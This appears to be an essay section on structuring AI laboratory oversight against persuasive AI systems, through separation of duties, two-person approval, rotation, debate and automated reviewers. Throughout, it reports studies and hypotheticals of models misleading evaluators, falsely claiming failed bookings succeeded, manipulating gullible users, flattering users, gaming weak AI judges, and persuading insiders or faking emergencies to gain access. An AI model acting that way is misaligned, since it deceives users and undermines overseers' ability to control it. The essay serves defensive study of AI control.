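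Specialised defences also deserve priority where nobody has started on them. When the ten-post laboratory has filled no posts, its total risk of takeover is 16%, and the first hard-power post lowers that by 3 percentage points. To match this, a shared measure using one post would have to cut the total risk by almost a fifth. Matching a specialised post becomes easier as the laboratory fills more of them.

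Some specialised measures take so little effort that the laboratory has no reason to wait. Staff can read a short warning about AI persuasion in a minute, though its effect may not last. Timing can also matter, because reliable lie detectors for AI may take years to develop, while a laboratory that plans to give an AI access to its servers next month can patch them now.

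## How should oversight be designed if overseers can be persuaded?

Several of the defences above fail if an AI persuades the one person who has to act on a warning. Training that person to resist may help for a while, but a laboratory can also organise its decisions so that persuading one person achieves less. Nuclear forces, auditors and banks have long done this because enemies and criminals can bribe or deceive even trusted staff.

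### Why approval is a poor test

An overseer's approval is weak evidence that an AI deserves it, partly because developers train models to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a separate model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the original model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's work before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program. After the training, they approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were barely more correct. They also approved wrong work more often, by up to 24.1 points for the story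 questions and 18.3 for the programs.

Later work casts doubt on those figures. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original study's code cut the stories short. In 86 to 88% of cases, the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The model that scored its answers saw no story at all. When they gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people.

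Wen's experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but it illustrates that when nobody can check the facts, training can reward little except sounding right. An overseer who approves requests about a system she doesn't understand is in much the same position as the model that scored answers without the story.

Training a model on users' ratings can also teach it manipulation that average results hide. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that it had booked their ticket, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings to honest reports of failure. In simulated therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of users who rewarded this, while treating nearly everyone else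 properly. Extra safety training did little to prevent this. Having an AI judge remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Gullible people would probably be harder to identify in real life, because the simulated users' backgrounds hinted at who was gullible.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which probably contributed. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but trial users liked it and the standard tests looked good, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and promised to block future releases over concerns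 like the testers' even when the measurements look good.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received more approval than average. The researchers usually couldn't tell whether any harm followed.

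A laboratory should decide whether to give an AI more access based on how often the AI's claims turn out to be false when someone who doesn't work with it checks them, not on whether the staff who work with it are pleased.

### Separating advice from decisions

In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings, a British bank, by losing about £827 million. He ran both the bank's trading in Singapore and the office that settled the trades, so he could hide his losses. The standard remedy is separation of duties, which means whoever makes a deal can't also approve or record it.

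In the laboratory story, the researchers who worked with the AI every day also decided what it could access. They could instead pass its requests to people who never talk to it. They should submit each request on a fixed form that covers what access the AI wants, what harm the access could allow and what evidence shows that the AI needs it. Without the form, the researchers may repeat the AI's best arguments to the people deciding.

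Those people will know less about the work, and they can judge only what reaches them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, observes that oversight depends on which outputs reviewers see as well as on how competent they are. An AI that sorts its own requests into routine and risky could keep dangerous ones from reviewers by marking them routine. People should set the sorting rules, and reviewers should also see a random sample of the requests marked routine.

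### Requiring two people

In an American missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. A laboratory could likewise require two people to approve any requested action that would be hard to reverse.

Suppose an AI approaches insiders one at a time. Each approach succeeds with a probability of 0.02, and the insider reports a failed approach with a probability of 0.05. One report is enough to stop the AI. Approaches that neither succeed nor lead to a report change nothing, so:

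chance of success before a report = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

If the AI needs two insiders who judge independently, its chance falls to 0.29 × 0.29, or about 8%. The table shows how other changes affect both figures.

| Situation | AI needs one insider | AI needs two insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 29% | 8% |
| Insiders report 20% of failed approaches | 9% | 0.9% |
| Insiders report 1% of failed approaches | 67% | 45% |
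| Managers act only on the second report | 50% | 20% |
| The argument that won over the first insider works on one in five of the others | 29% | 24% |

Raising the reporting rate from 5% to 20% helps about as much as requiring a second insider. A laboratory could encourage reports by thanking people for them, even when the reported request turns out to be innocent. But an AI might begin with hints too mild for anyone to think of reporting, and the 1% row shows how much that would help it.

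The last row shows why two signatures may give much less protection than they seem to. Once the AI finds an argument that persuades one person, it can try it on everyone else, and the argument is especially likely to persuade colleagues with the same training and worries. The second approver should therefore come from another part of the organisation and record a decision before hearing the first approver's reasons.

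Shared advisers cause the same problem. If both approvers read a summary written by the AI that made the request, one false summary can mislead both. Using several AIs may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which an automated judge was confident and disagreed with the correct label. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but agreement this close means the jury added almost no protection.

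Giving an AI more power should require two overseers to approve, but either one should be able to stop it alone. Suppose the AI has an independent 5% chance of talking each overseer out of a necessary shutdown. If the shutdown requires both overseers, it fails about 10% of the time. If either can order it alone, it fails only 0.25% of the time.

### Rules that no conversation can change

If an overseer decides every case on its merits, the AI can argue each time. A laboratory could decide in advance that no AI may handle its own weights, and that changing this rule takes 30 days and a vote by people outside the project. An engineer persuaded by the AI would then have no authority to make an exception. The delay also helps because most of the effect of a short conversation fades, although an AI that can still talk to the voters can use the 30 days to keep persuading them.

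Fixed rules will sometimes block something good, such as an urgent repair that only the AI can make. An exception for emergencies would solve that, but it would also give the AI a reason to fake an emergency. Fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent to get around the usual checks. Emergency powers are safer if they allow people only to stop or isolate systems, and never to give an AI more access.

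### Checking through a second channel

Overseers can check an AI's claims against records it cannot edit, or speak to the person it quotes. This would help the politician whose half-dozen sources all came from her AI. A careful company does the same when a supplier sends new bank details, by phoning the supplier on a number it already has. Such a call to the chief financial officer would probably have saved Arup $25.6 million.

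*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested another AI as the second channel. In the study, 120 people made decisions about hiring, investments, business strategy and access to computer files, with help from an AI that sometimes had a hidden aim. When it did, it steered people to its target choice 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a separate AI read the conversation and privately warned people of possible manipulation. The AI giving the warnings was a weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging for anyone who has to oversee a more capable AI.

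However, the manipulator had instructions to steer people but none to fool the adviser. The adviser also saw only the conversation, so it would have had trouble spotting a well-made lie about anything else.

The adviser's warnings reduced the success of honest AIs by 8.6 points. If one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, the adviser would spoil about 245 honest ones for each manipulation it prevented. That is far too many for everyday work but may be acceptable for rare, dangerous decisions. In the file-access task, people who became too cautious usually offered narrower access, such as to a single file, which is often what a security team would want.

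### Rotating overseers

American law makes the lead partner on a public company's audit step down after five years, and many banks require staff in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks of leave. A replacement may notice what a colleague has been hiding or has stopped questioning.

Rotation also limits how long an AI can build trust with one overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of being persuaded in each of her first six months and a 5% chance in each month after that. Over two years, the chance that she is persuaded would be 63%. With a new overseer every six months, the chance that any of them is persuaded would fall to 21%.

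Rotating overseers can increase the risk of manipulation, because newcomers may be the easiest to fool when they don't yet know which requests are unusual. Suppose an overseer has a 5% chance of being fooled in the first month and a 1% chance in every later month. Replacing the overseer every six months then raises the chance that someone is fooled within two years from 25% to 33%. New overseers should therefore train with an experienced person before they can approve anything.

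The evidence on which pattern is more realistic is mixed. Jones and colleagues also tested written hints. When participants learned the right answers as they went, hints with a good record persuaded them 25% of the time, compared with 67% for an AI with a good record. The results are consistent with AIs being more persuasive than written hints and with a good record separately increasing persuasiveness, so an AI that keeps being right may become more persuasive. But persuaders did worse in the final round than in the first under every condition, which gives reason to doubt that people always become easier to persuade over time. The experiment doesn't establish what would happen over two years.

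### Evidence that doesn't depend on trust

The best evidence is convincing even if it comes from a liar. For example, a program called a proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical proof, so people don't have to trust or even understand whoever wrote it. They still have to make sure the proof establishes what they wanted to know. A proof that a program never deletes a file doesn't show that it never sends one to an outside server.

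Most requests for access don't come with a proof, but overseers can often ask for something they can test themselves. If an AI says it has fixed a security flaw, staff can run the old attack again on a separate machine. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses such checks using two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If the rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim gets through at most 15% of the time. Three independent checks would reduce that to at most about 0.3%. But an AI that can persuade a reviewer to skip a step can raise the second rate, so someone other than that reviewer should choose and run the checks.

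### Limiting what the AI can say

Human debaters matched AI at persuasion once researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' own length and speed, so a laboratory could set similar limits on an AI's messages to overseers. For example, it could allow the AI 150 words per request and delay its reply to any question until the next day. The AI would then be less able to flood overseers with claims that nobody has time to check.

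Short messages also leave out things an overseer needs to know. An honest AI may be unable to explain a complicated danger in 150 words, and a dishonest one can choose the few true facts that help its case. A word limit works better if overseers can look up the underlying records themselves.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also recommends against giving AIs across a government a huge shared memory. In a laboratory, an AI with such a memory could use an argument that worked on one approver to persuade the next. Separate memories might therefore bring the AI's chance of persuading two insiders closer to 8% than to 24%. They would help less if every copy of the model comes up with the same argument, or if the copies leave notes for one another in shared documents. Separating memories would also make the AI forget useful things about its work,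 so a laboratory might reasonably separate only the AI's records of conversations with overseers.

### Debate between AIs

An overseer can also hear from an AI that argues the other side. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs defend different answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, did not improve it. The debate result is encouraging, but still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgements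 by weighted voting raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The experiments also suggest that approvers should vote before they talk. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, members in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In diverse panels, they abandoned wrong answers more often.

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that one independent critique gave AI judges most of the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The critique helped in three of five pairings of models, cutting approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them, a mistake that a human overseer could also make.

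Overseers can ask even a single AI to argue both for and against an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which people saw answers to hard science problems, and half the answers were wrong. An explanation of why the answer was right raised the share of answers people accepted from 57.3% to 66.0%. Arguments for and against the answer left acceptance unchanged but raised people's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4%. That improvement could be chance, since each group had only 25 people, and showing the model's raw reasoning gave the same accuracy.

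Debate has several weaknesses as a safeguard:

- Debaters cheat. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes AIs that gave fake evidence, sounded more certain than they should have or copied each other's arguments instead of checking them.
- A dishonest debater may make an argument so complicated that even an honest opponent can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a method that reduces this problem, but its guarantees hold only on average, and it can't judge some questions accurately even when both debaters know the answer.
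- The AIs may cooperate against the overseer, especially if they are copies of the same model.
- An overseer who sees two AIs disagree may give up, side with her favourite or dismiss the matter as an ordinary mistake.

A rule made in advance can deal with the last problem. If the critic objects to a request, for example, the laboratory could refuse it until a person has checked the disputed fact. A dishonest critic could then delay requests, but it couldn't gain access for anyone.

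### Delay and rubber-stamping

All these precautions slow work down. If an AI makes 500 requests a day and two people spend five minutes each on every request, the reviews take 83 hours of staff time, which would fill the working day of more than ten people. If only five of the requests are hard to reverse, reviewing those takes 50 minutes. A laboratory can therefore apply strict rules to a few dangerous actions, but applying them to everything would take a lot of staff time and encourage staff to find ways round them.

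Delay also puts a cautious laboratory at a disadvantage against rivals that trust their AIs more. Financial audits are slow and expensive too, but they don't put a company behind its competitors if the law requires all of them to be audited. Common rules for the most dangerous approvals could similarly protect careful laboratories, provided foreign competitors accept comparable rules.

Requiring more signatures can make each reviewer less careful. Suppose one reviewer alone catches 90% of bad requests. With two, each may assume that the other has looked properly, and catch only 60%. Together they would catch 84%, which is less than one careful reviewer would. Laboratories can test for this by adding harmless fake requests that reviewers ought to refuse. Reviewers who approve them are either overworked or not reading, and adding a third reviewer would probably not help.

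### Automated overseers

AI overseers don't get tired and can read every request, but other AIs can learn to exploit them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI as the judge. The model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, but the critic also learned to win by writing at length until the researchers limited it to 150 words. That limit can prevent the critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

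Other automated overseers are too strict. *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements and found that detailed accounts of how an AI had done its work made some overseers confidently reject correct work but did not make them miss errors.

Requiring more evidence or paperwork from an AI reviewer has unpredictable effects. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compared AI reviewers that could overrule another AI freely with reviewers that needed evidence to do so. The evidence rule raised the share of best possible decisions by 6.3 percentage points with one model and lowered it by 2.1 with another. Making reviewers fill in a longer record also helped one model and hurt the other.

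A laboratory can limit the damage from these mistakes by letting automated overseers refuse dangerous requests but never approve them. An overseer that is too strict would then cause delays, and if an AI has learned to fool the overseer, two people would still have to check the request themselves.
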